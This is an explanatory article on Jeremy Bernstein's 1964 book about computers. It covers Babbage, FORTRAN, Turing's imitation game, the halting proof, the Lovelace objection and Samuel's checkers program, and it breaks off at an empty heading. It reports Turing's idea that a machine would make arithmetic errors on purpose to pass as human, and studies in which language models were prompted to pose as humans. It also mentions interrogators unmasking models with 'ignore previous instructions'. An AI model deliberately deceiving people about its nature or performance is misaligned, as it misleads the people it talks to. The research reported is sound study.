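# Jeremy Bernstein's The Analytical Engine on whether computers can think

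## What is The Analytical Engine, and what did it set out to explain?

*The Analytical Engine: Computers, Past, Present, and Future* is a short popular book about computers by the American physicist Jeremy Bernstein. Random House published it in 1964. The title comes from a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing in the 1830s and never completed, which would have read its instructions from punched cards. Most of the book explains to readers without technical training how computers came about, how they work and how people give them problems to solve. It also compares computers with the human brain and covers some of the work of the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing showed that no single program can answer every question of certain well-defined kinds, and he later proposed the imitation game as a way to decide whether a machine can think.

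### The author

Bernstein (1929–2025) worked on elementary particles and cosmology. According to The Aspen Times' obituary, *Jeremy Bernstein*, he took his doctorate at Harvard in 1955 under Julian Schwinger, with a thesis on deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. He was a member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from September 1957 to June 1959, according to its *Jeremy Bernstein* page. He was an associate professor at New York University when he wrote about computers, and moved to the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey in 1967.

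Bernstein's second career, as a writer, began almost by accident. According to the reference entry *Bernstein, Jeremy 1929-*, he wrote an essay in 1960 about teaching at a summer school in Corsica, and friends suggested that he send it to *The New Yorker*. Months later the magazine accepted it and asked for anything else he might write "about science as a form of experience". He stayed on its staff for more than thirty years, though sources differ by a year or two on when he started and left. The magazine's phrase fits *The Analytical Engine* rather well, since Bernstein includes his own attempts to learn about computers in the story.

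He seems to have learned the trade from the magazine's editor, William Shawn. In an interview, *William Shawn* (Bernstein, 2011), he described walking into Shawn's office and finding one of his pieces cut up on the floor, where Shawn was moving the parts around by hand. Shawn then gave him three pages of questions, which Bernstein called "the only writing course I ever had". He did not name the piece, so it is unclear whether it was one of those on computers.

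### From magazine to book

The title *The Analytical Engine* first appeared on two profiles in *The New Yorker* in October 1963. The Computer History Museum holds a proof of the second among the papers of J. Presper Eckert, who helped design ENIAC, an early electronic computer. It is unclear how Eckert got the proof, but the magazine may have wanted him to check it.

The book followed in mid-1964. A library record of Bernstein's *The Analytical Engine* (1964) lists 113 pages plus eleven of front matter. Some catalogues give the date as 1963, including that of one Malaysian university library, which lists the Random House edition as Bernstein (1963), *The Analytical Engine*. The most likely reason, though this is a guess, is that part of the text appeared in the magazine that year and a cataloguer copied the earlier date from the copyright notice. The evidence for 1964 is much stronger. The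 Library of Congress number in Open Library's entry for *The Analytical Engine* begins with 64, and the bookseller Wonder Book's listing for *The Analytical Engine* (1964) dates publication to June of that year, the month the first review appeared.

Secker & Warburg published the London edition, *The Analytical Engine* (1965), at 126 pages. Its bibliography fills six pages where the American one fills two, so Bernstein may have added to the reading list. William Morrow in New York later published *The Analytical Engine* (1981), which its catalogue record describes as newly revised; the reference entry on Bernstein dates it 1982. Bernstein had returned to the subject by then. Today in Science History, a website of sourced quotations, dates "A.I.", his profile of the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, to 14 December 1981. Because of the revision, a sentence in the Morrow edition may have been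 written seventeen years after the original, so anyone who wants to know what Bernstein thought in 1964 would need to compare it with the Random House text.

### What the book contains

The best contemporary description is a short notice by Kirkus Reviews (1964), dated 1 June. The reviewer called the work less a book than "an engaging essay in five parts", and said it covered how a person programs a problem in FORTRAN, Babbage's experiments and frustrations, the theory behind computer design, how computers compare with mental processes, and "a little of Turing's important work", including the principle of unsolvability. The library summary lists much the same subjects and adds the uses of computers in science and industry.

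This second-hand account of the book relies on that review, library and booksellers' records, and a few sentences that later writers quoted, rather than the text of the 1963 profiles or any edition. The 2011 interview and the reference entry quote Bernstein at some length, but about his education, his writing and his editor, not computers. It is therefore fairly certain which subjects the book covers, but not what he argued about them.

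Even so, the records give a rough idea of how much space each subject got. If the five parts are about equal, each takes up a little over twenty of the book's 113 pages. Today in Science History's *Howard Hathaway Aiken Quotes* places one remark about Babbage on page 52, which suggests that Bernstein was still discussing the history of the machines, or had returned to it, nearly halfway through. The Kirkus reviewer's "a little" suggests that the treatment of Turing is brief. The book is mainly about computers, with some pages on whether machines can think.

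The Analytical Engine combines a brief history of computers with Bernstein's experiences "while learning to work with them", according to Wonder Book's listing. Kirkus Reviews called it "a very personal introduction". Neither source gives details of his lessons, but he probably learned FORTRAN, since the Kirkus reviewer singled out his account of it for praise ("an eminently fine job").

The same reviewer gave the book modest praise overall, calling it a good general introduction, useful for getting acquainted with the subject. In Britain, Payne (1966), of the Brighton College of Education, reviewed the London edition, priced at sixteen shillings, in a journal of the Mathematical Association, so the book reached people who trained mathematics teachers. It sold well enough to have a fifth printing in 1966, as a secondhand copy of Bernstein's *The Analytical Engine* (1964) shows. Bernstein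 won the Westinghouse Prize for science writing in 1964, though the reference entry does not link the prize to a particular work.

### Babbage's engine

Babbage had already tried to build a calculating machine, the Difference Engine, but completed only a simple model because the craftsmen of the day could not make its parts precisely enough. His second design was more ambitious. Time's *Big Dimwits and Little Geniuses* lists its main parts as a "store" that held numbers, a "mill" that operated on them, a control unit, and a means of getting data in and results out. Roughly, a card would have specified which numbers to fetch from the store, the mill would have added or multiplied them, and the result would have gone back to the store before the next card came up.

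Babbage took the idea of punched cards from the Jacquard loom, in which a string of cards controlled which threads the shuttle passed over. His engine was programmable in the sense that a different string of cards would have made it carry out a different calculation, just as a different string made the loom weave a different pattern. According to Bruderer's *Charles Babbage and the Loom*, the design also provided for conditional branching, so the machine could take one course or another depending on a result it had just reached. Steam would have driven it, and Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* estimates that one addition would have taken about three seconds. Babbage had assembled only a few small parts when he died in 1871.

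Bernstein published his book in 1964, when it was hard to write accurately about Babbage. Collier (1970), in *The Little Engines that Could've*, a Harvard thesis, complained that every computer text had a section on Babbage and that all of them drew on the same scanty nineteenth-century material, while the mass of manuscripts in England lay almost untouched. Scholars went through those papers only in the 1970s, according to Scientific American's *The Origin of Computing*, too late for Bernstein to use their work.

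Howard Aiken's remark on page 52 is an example. Aiken, who led the building of the Harvard Mark I in the 1940s, said that if Babbage had lived seventy-five years later, he himself "would have been out of a job". The remark makes the Mark I sound like a direct descendant of Babbage's engine. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Howard Hathaway Aiken*, however, people have seriously misjudged Aiken by assuming that he depended heavily on Babbage's ideas.

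The Mark I did arithmetic with thousands of small switches that clicked open and shut. Bernstein wrote that it sounded "like a roomful of ladies knitting", a phrase that Time's *The Numbers Game* quotes without citing where he wrote it. The machine could multiply two 23-digit numbers in under five seconds.

### The stored program

Babbage's design kept its instructions on cards, and the Mark I kept them on punched tape. Both kept numbers separately from instructions, and the machine could change only the numbers. Later stored-program computers keep both in the same memory and in the same form.

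That form is a string of ones and zeros, since a switch has two positions. The number 26 becomes 11010 (sixteen plus eight plus two). Instructions are also numbers, in a code that the designers choose. Suppose, in decimal digits, that 1200 means "add the contents of memory cell 200 to the running total", with the 1 standing for addition and the 200 for the cell. Because the instruction is a number, the program can do arithmetic on it. Adding 1 to 1200 gives 1201, which means "add the contents of cell 201". By repeating a handful of instructions and changing one of them each time, the program can add up a hundred figures, or ten thousand.

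On early machines, the trick saved programmers a lot of writing. It also let a program treat another program as data, which has some bearing on the Lovelace objection, the old argument that a computer originates nothing because it does only what people know how to order it to do.

### FORTRAN

The most familiar program of this sort in Bernstein's day was the compiler for FORTRAN, short for "formula translation". John Backus's team at IBM expected to finish it in six months but took nearly three years and released it in 1957, according to The New York Times. Petzold (2007) reproduces IBM's early description of FORTRAN as a set of programs that let the IBM 704 computer accept a problem in something close to mathematical notation and automatically turn it into a fast program.

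Here is how a programmer might ask for the average of a hundred numbers:

```
      SUM = 0.0
      DO 10 I = 1, 100
   10 SUM = SUM + X(I)
      AVG = SUM / 100.0
```

The first line sets a running total to zero. The second tells the machine to repeat everything down to the line labeled 10, with I set to 1, then 2, and so on up to 100. In the third line, X(I) is the I-th number on a list. The equals sign here means "work out the right-hand side and put the answer in the place on the left", which is why SUM can appear on both sides. The last line does the division.

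These four lines don't mention memory cells. The compiler assigns locations to SUM and the list X, and generates the instructions needed to fetch, add, count and jump back. A physicist could therefore learn to use a computer without learning its machine code, which made FORTRAN a natural choice for a beginners' book.

Customers were suspicious of compilers at first. Petzold quotes Jean Sammet, who wrote about the history of programming languages in 1969, on the customers' chief objection, which was their doubt that a compiler could produce code as good as their best programmers wrote. This was a small, practical version of the doubt about whether computers can think. Customers were questioning whether a program could do what people had regarded as skilled work as well as they did.

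### What a computer cost in 1963

A February advertisement in the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1964) offered the PDP-5, one of the cheaper computers, for $27,000. Its memory held 1,024 or 4,096 words of twelve binary digits each, so the larger version stored about six kilobytes, or three pages of typescript. It did 55,555 additions a second. Babbage's engine, at three seconds per addition, would have needed about forty-six hours to do that many.

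Time on large scientific machines was expensive. Krakauer, recalling a programming course of the 1960s, puts it at around $300 an hour for an IBM 7094, or about $2.6 million for a year of running day and night. Each student got a few minutes in total. Students punched each program onto a deck of cards and handed it in, and the computer centre combined many decks into a batch and ran them one after another. People who used a computer this way did not interact with it while it worked, unlike in the typed conversation that Turing had imagined.

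## How did Turing propose to decide whether a machine can think?

The Kirkus Reviews notice mentions only one of Turing's ideas, unsolvability. Bernstein may have quoted and endorsed the imitation game in 1964, or he may have left it out.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing started from the question "Can machines think?" but quickly replaced it with a game. He wrote that if the meaning of "machine" and "think" depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd.

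A man, a woman and an interrogator play the game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and types questions to them. At the end, the interrogator has to say which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he can describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

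A machine then takes the man's place. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. He set no fixed pass mark. Later in the paper he had a man take the woman's part, so it is not entirely clear whether the machine should imitate a woman or any person. Most later researchers have had it imitate a person of either sex.

Typed answers hide looks and voices, which Turing considered irrelevant, and leave the interrogator free to ask about almost anything. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate in fifteen seconds, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764. It answers 105621, which is too small by a hundred. Turing didn't comment on the error, but he argued later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose,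 because perfect accuracy would give it away.

This suggests one way the game is unfair to machines. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the interrogator identifies the machine at once. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play well. On his view, then, passing the game would be good evidence of thought, even though failing it would prove very little.

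### The forecast

Turing expected that in about fifty years, around 2000, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about a billion to play the game well. An average interrogator would then have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

Turing measured storage in what were in effect binary digits, so a billion of them comes to about 125 megabytes. He put the capacity of the Manchester computer, then one of the few in operation, at about 165,000 digits, roughly a six-thousandth of what he thought the game would need. The larger version of the 1964 PDP-5 held about 49,000 digits in its main memory.

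*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 70% belongs to a separate prediction, though people often treat it as the pass mark. An interrogator guessing at random would be right half the time, so Turing was allowing for interrogators who could do noticeably better than chance. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

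### The universal machine

Turing let only digital computers play the imitation game. He defended this choice, which seems narrow for a question about machines in general, with an idea from his earlier work in logic.

His example was a wheel with three positions. It clicks on to the next position every second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in the third position. A small table describes the machine completely:

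| | Wheel at 1 | Wheel at 2 | Wheel at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever off | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Next position, lever on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

A computer with this table in its memory can imitate the wheel. It looks up the present position and the setting of the lever, records the next position, and reports whether the lamp is on. A programmer can make it imitate another machine by giving it a different table. With enough memory and speed, the computer can imitate any machine that moves in distinct steps between a finite number of states. Turing called such a computer universal. The stored program makes this convenient, since the computer can store the description of the other machine as data.

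Turing had worked out the theory in 1936, using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. By 1950 he had applied it to Babbage's engine, which he also considered universal, although he estimated that it would have run about a hundred times slower than the Manchester machine. Since Babbage's design was entirely mechanical, Turing concluded that it did not matter in theory that computers and nerves both use electricity.

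If one digital computer can play the imitation game well, any other can too, given enough memory and speed and the right program. Turing could therefore ask about a single computer instead of every possible machine. This universality does not guarantee that the right program exists, and Turing could only predict that it would.

### A question no program can always answer

The 1936 paper also contained what Bernstein's reviewer called the principle of unsolvability. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure that would tell provable mathematical statements from unprovable ones, and Turing proved that there is none. Textbooks usually present a simpler, related problem called the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

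Turing did not formulate the halting problem in those terms. *Turing and the Halting Problem* (2007) traces the reformulation to a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene and the name's appearance in print to a 1958 book by Martin Davis, so the term was still fairly new when Bernstein wrote his profiles.

For some programs, it is obvious whether they will stop. The FORTRAN program that averages a hundred numbers stops after a hundred additions. But suppose a program goes through the even numbers from four upwards and stops only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it stops would tell us whether Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. A reliable halting checker would settle many mathematical questions in this way.

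The proof that no such checker exists is short.

1. Suppose that there is one, and call it H. Give H any program and any input, and it always replies, correctly, either "halts" or "runs forever".
2. A program is a string of digits, so it can serve as input to a program, including itself.
3. Use H to write a new program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does the opposite of what H predicts P will do with its own text:

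```
D(P):
    if H(P, P) replies "halts", loop forever
    if H(P, P) replies "runs forever", stop
```

4. Now run D on its own text. If H replies that D halts, D loops forever. If H replies that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, although the first step assumed that it is always right. So H cannot exist.

A programmer can still write a checker that is right about many programs and gives up on the rest. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. Since a real computer has a finite number of states, a larger machine could in principle follow it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was looping. But Turing said the Manchester machine had about 2 to the power 165,000 states, so this method is impossible in practice.

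### Does unsolvability limit machine thought?

In 1950, Turing replied to a series of objections, including Lovelace's. One, which he called the mathematical objection, starts from his own theorem. A computer set up to answer yes-or-no questions will give a wrong answer, or never answer, when asked certain questions about machines related to it in a certain way. A person who follows the proof can see the right answer. According to the objection, people can therefore do something that machines cannot.

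Turing replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. He accepted that people genuinely feel superior when they catch a machine in an error. But he wrote that people often give wrong answers too, and that each success is over only one machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

The halting proof shows what he meant. Suppose someone offers a program, H1, as a halting checker, and H1 outputs that D1, the contrary program made from it, will run forever on its own text. D1 then stops, and anyone who follows the argument knows that H1 was wrong. But a programmer can add a line to H1 with the right answer about D1 and call the result H2. H2 will fail on D2, the contrary program made from it, and yet another checker can get D2 right. Another checker can therefore correct each checker's mistake, just as a person can. For the objection to work,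 a person would have to be able to answer correctly about every program, and the theorem gives no reason to believe that anyone can.

It is also hard to see how an interrogator could use the theorem in the game. The question would have to include a full description of the machine, and the human witness probably couldn't answer it either.

### Consciousness

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised a different objection in a 1949 lecture. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. A machine that merely signalled pleasure or grief would not meet his standard.

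Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this view means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, you could only know that another person thinks by being that person. Instead of arguing about this, he wrote, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing then imagined giving the sonnet-writing machine an oral examination. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr. Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine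 that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only the machine itself could know. It is weaker against the milder view that someone can doubt a machine has feelings without doubting that other people do. People credit one another with feelings partly because they have the same kind of body and brain, which a computer lacks. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering the question about the game.

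### Bernstein on Turing in the 1980s

Bernstein wrote about Turing again in 1986, when he reviewed Andrew Hodges's biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma* in *The New Yorker*. Saler's *Alan Turing in three words* quotes Bernstein's complaint about Hodges's "polemical emphasis on Turing's sexuality" and his view that the book would have been more powerful "if it had left more unsaid". An English court convicted Turing in 1952 over a relationship with a man, and he died of cyanide poisoning two years later.

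Hodges thought Turing's life as a gay man had some bearing on the test. In his view, Turing was living an imitation game of his own, because others accepted him as someone he was not. Saler agrees and considers Turing's romantic life essential to understanding him. Hodges's reading may help explain why Turing thought of the game, but it cannot show whether the game is a good test. Bernstein's view on that question is not clear from the lines Saler quotes.

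Bernstein came closer to the question in "A.I.", his 1981 profile of Marvin Minsky. He remarked that backgammon in effect had a machine as world champion, which gave Afflictor's *Backgammon Is Now The First Board Or Card Game* its headline. He then asked what would happen to people's sense of their own worth as machines evolved and their output became harder to tell from people's own. Turing had treated this kind of worry more briskly. He thought that people who hoped machines could never think, because the consequences would be too dreadful, needed consolation rather than refutation.

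### How the test has gone

No program fulfilled Turing's forecast by 2000. The first strong results came with large language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk to a single partner for five minutes and then say whether it was human. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA (a simple rule-based program from the 1960s) and only 67% for real people.

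An interrogator who talks to only one partner cannot directly compare a machine with a person, which Turing's game allows. The same researchers released results from a three-party version in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was the person. The researchers analyzed 1,023 of these games.

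The researchers told some of the models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background information. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human. It includes a later experiment in which 205 people played 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

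| Program | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | – |

To meet Turing's forecast, a program had to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did so even without the persona, about twenty-five years later than he predicted, although the undergraduate interrogators alone still identified them slightly more than 70% of the time. Turing's actual criterion is harder to apply because Jones and Bergen did not run the game between a man and a woman for comparison. They used a 50% threshold instead, and both models passed it with the persona.

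Oddly, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the real humans. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a program can fit that idea better than a real person does. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because they thought it was too rude to be AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

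The interrogators' questions support that reading. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so few conversations resembled Turing's example of questioning a witness about a sonnet. They were most often right when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, rejects the common complaint that Turing overlooked how easily people are fooled. He traces it largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and reinterpreted the test. The experiments give the complaint some support, but interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine more than three-quarters of the time in the same experiment that GPT-4.5 passed. A pass is therefore good evidence that a program can hold a short conversation as convincingly as a person, at least with untrained questioners.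 It is weaker evidence of the understanding that Turing's examiner was looking for, and it does not answer Jefferson's question about feeling.

Later researchers have made the game longer or the questioners better informed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran it in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but only two of the 23 judgments that relied on it were correct. The researchers counted any result not significantly different from chance as a pass, which is a fairly easy standard to meet with only 36 games. They also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it.

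Wellyanto and colleagues gave a program the harder task of imitating one of the researchers to people who knew that researcher. The program drew on ten years of the researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the program in 13 of 20 rounds. When the researcher's friends also did the imitation, the interrogators chose the program over them in 7 of 10 rounds. Both results are close enough to even that they could be due to chance.

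## Does a computer do only what it is told?

It is unclear whether Bernstein discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's engine could originate nothing. The Kirkus review mentions his account of Babbage but does not mention Lovelace. He had probably come across the remark, since the physicist Douglas Hartree quoted it in 1949 and Turing did in 1950.

### What Lovelace wrote

Lovelace was the daughter of the poet Lord Byron. She met Babbage in 1833, when she was 17 and he was showing visitors a model of his earlier Difference Engine, which her mother called "the thinking machine". In 1840 Babbage lectured on his new design in Turin, and an Italian military engineer, Luigi Menabrea, wrote a French article based on the lectures. Lovelace translated it and, at Babbage's suggestion, added long notes, which came out with the translation in 1843. According to Green, in *Was Babbage's Analytical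 Engine an Instrument of Psychological Research?*, Babbage contributed significantly to both the article and the notes, so it is hard to be sure whose opinions they contain.

Lovelace begins the famous passage in Note G by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of what the engine could do, because people tend to overrate a new thing and then undervalue it when it disappoints them. She then writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It can do anything that people know how to order it to do, but it cannot anticipate mathematical truths. Its job is to help people in "making available what we are already acquainted with". An essay in The American Scholar treats this as the definitive statement of what computers are and can be.

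Lovelace still thought that the engine could work on things other than numbers, provided that somebody could express the relations between them as rules. If the rules of harmony could be put in this form, she wrote, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". Green points out that she meant the same operations could apply to notes as well as to numbers, not that the engine was intelligent enough to compose. This is consistent with Note G, since a person would still have to supply the rules. But the engine might then produce a piece that nobody had ever heard, so whether it can "originate" anything depends on what the word means.

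Menabrea wrote in *On the Mathematical Principles of the Analytical Engine* that the engine had to exclude all trial and guesswork, because it could not think and was "simply an automaton" that obeyed the laws people gave it. In a footnote to her translation, Lovelace warned readers not to take this "in too unqualified a manner", since the engine could find out, by feeling about, which of several things had happened. Green thinks she probably meant conditional branching, and reads the footnote as softening Menabrea's denial that the engine thinks. But the footnote mark comes after the sentence about guesswork and before the one about thinking, so she may have meant only that the engine could do a little guessing.

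### Three claims in one

People who say that a computer does only what it is told may mean any of these:

- A computer follows its program.
- A computer cannot surprise the person who programmed it.
- A computer cannot originate anything.

Barring hardware faults, a computer does follow its program, but the programmer may not know what will happen. For example, a programmer can understand every line of a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether the program will ever stop.

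Surprise is not enough for originality either, since a computer that prints random digits or has a loose wire will also surprise people. Bodleian Libraries' *Ada Lovelace and the Analytical Engine* (2018) blurs this distinction when it summarizes Turing as suggesting that people can order a machine to be original by programming it to give answers they cannot predict. It is more plausible that originality requires some unpredictability, because if a programmer could foresee every detail of a machine's output, it would be odd to credit the machine with originating any of it.

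So the fact that a computer follows its program doesn't show that it originates nothing without a further premise, perhaps that whatever follows from a set of instructions is the work of the person who wrote them. This premise is doubtful. Every possible game of checkers follows from the rules, but nobody credits the inventor of the rules with every clever combination that players have found.

As Turing pointed out in a footnote, Lovelace did not write that the engine can do *only* what people know how to order it to do. Taken alone, her sentence describes what the engine can do without setting a limit. But the sentence before it does set one, so the missing "only" makes less difference to her position than it might seem.

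### Turing's reply

Turing began by agreeing with Hartree, who had written that Lovelace's remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn. Hartree thought that whether anyone could build it was an open and exciting question, but the machines of Lovelace's time did not seem to have this property. On this reading, she was reporting the evidence she had, not making a claim about all machines.

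Turing then went further than Hartree. He argued that if any digital computer can think for itself, Babbage's engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed, because it was universal and could have imitated the other machine. This argument is correct, but it shows only that Babbage's engine was in principle as capable as a modern computer. It leaves open whether either can originate anything.

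Turing drew on his own experience to answer the claim that machines never surprise anyone: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He said this was mostly because he did his calculations in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result. He expected critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act of his own and were no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

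The critics have a point that a mistake about a voltage is a poor example of machine originality. Turing's explanation of why people expect no surprises from computers is better. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too. If that were true, mathematicians and computers would gain nothing by working out consequences.

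### The child machine

Turing's main answer came at the end of the paper, where he considered how to write a program good enough for the imitation game. He thought the program would need about a billion digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish it in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he wanted a faster method.

Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does but with an intelligent person choosing the changes.

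Part of the teaching would use rewards, which would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments, which would make it less likely. Turing saw that this would be slow, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information they can give the pupil. The teacher would therefore also need to give the machine orders and facts in some kind of language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

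A machine can follow fixed rules and also change its rules, because the program that governs learning stays fixed while what the machine learns can change. Turing compared this seeming contradiction to the United States Constitution, which stays much the same while the laws made under it come and go.

The idea of a machine that learns is a stronger reply to the Lovelace objection than the point about voltages. Turing wrote that a teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. The programmer has told the machine to learn but has not specified what it does as a result, and may not know how to. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments that such a machine would work. Within a few years there was a program that could be used to test the idea.

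### How Samuel's program chose a move

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explained that he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning.

No computer of the time could play checkers by working out every possibility. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10^40, which would take 10^21 centuries to consider at three choices per billionth of a second. Instead, his program looked a few moves ahead. Early in the game it usually examined at least three moves, counting each side's turn as one, and it looked further if a capture was pending, since a position in the middle of an exchange is hard to judge. It never looked more than twenty moves ahead. A move usually took about thirty seconds on an IBM 704.

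When the program stopped looking ahead, it scored the position with an evaluation function. Samuel's function added up features of the board, such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight for its importance. He counted a king as one and a half ordinary pieces.

The program values each move by the reply that would be worst for the machine, because the opponent will try to keep it from reaching the position with the highest score. Suppose that one move leads to a score of +50 or −7, depending on the opponent's reply, and another leads to +3 or +7. The program values the moves at −7 and +3 and picks the second. It repeats this calculation backwards from the end of the look-ahead to the present position, in a procedure that programmers call minimax.

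### How it learned

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had met, along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. Suppose it looks three moves ahead and reaches a stored position. The stored score already accounts for three further moves, so the program gets the benefit of looking six moves ahead while searching only three. It can then store the new score and build on it in a later game.

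With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so Samuel's checkers program scored all the moves equally and did not favor those that won sooner. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly each time the program carried it back a move, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one and a slow loss higher than a quick one. He called this a sense of direction, and several of his early attempts to make the program learn failed because it lacked one.

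The other method changed the weights in the evaluation function. Samuel had the program play against a copy of itself. One side, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta for the next game. If Alpha lost too often, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights in case Alpha had got stuck.

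Alpha learned by comparing two scores for the same position, one calculated directly from the board and one obtained by looking ahead. The look-ahead score is usually more reliable, so a difference between them suggests that the weights are wrong.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. The evaluation function has two features: the machine's lead in pieces, which has a fixed weight of 4, and its lead in pieces in the centre of the board, which has a weight of 1. The sides are now level in pieces, but the machine has two more in the centre. The program looks ahead and finds that, with best play, it will win a piece but lose its lead in the centre.

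| Position | Lead in pieces | Lead in centre | Score with centre weight 1 | Score with centre weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| After looking ahead | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The direct score of 2 was a poor prediction of the 4 that looking ahead produced. The lead in the centre was the only feature in the machine's favour, so its weight was probably too low. Raising it to 1.5 brings the direct score up to 3 and halves the error.

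The change can affect later moves. Suppose that the program has to choose between being one piece ahead with no lead in the centre, and being level in pieces with a lead of three in the centre. With the old weight, it scores these 4 and 3 and takes the piece. With the new weight, it scores them 4 and 4.5 and takes the centre. Nobody told it to do that in this position. (Samuel's program was more cautious than this example. It kept a running record of how often each feature pointed in the same direction as the error, and set the weights from that.)

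### What the program got from Samuel

Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of playing time, a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who had written its program. Beating the programmer is the relevant standard for the Lovelace objection, though it isn't a high one in checkers. Samuel could write instructions for improving at the game even though he could not have written instructions for playing better than he knew how.

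Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that people thought mattered in checkers. He had tried scoring positions by abstract methods that ignored the usual ideas about the game, but none of them worked. He also fixed the sign of the piece advantage, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Samuel described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

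But he refused to give it standard openings or other ready-made advice. The program had to learn how much each feature mattered and, in some cases, whether it was good or bad. It could not set its own goal or add features to the list.

Turing had hoped for something more general. Samuel distinguished between a randomly connected network that could learn almost anything through reward and punishment and a highly organized program designed to learn "only certain specific things". He chose the program because it was practical at the time. It is good evidence that a machine can acquire skill its programmer lacks, but only weak evidence that anyone could educate a child machine.

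### The games against Nealey

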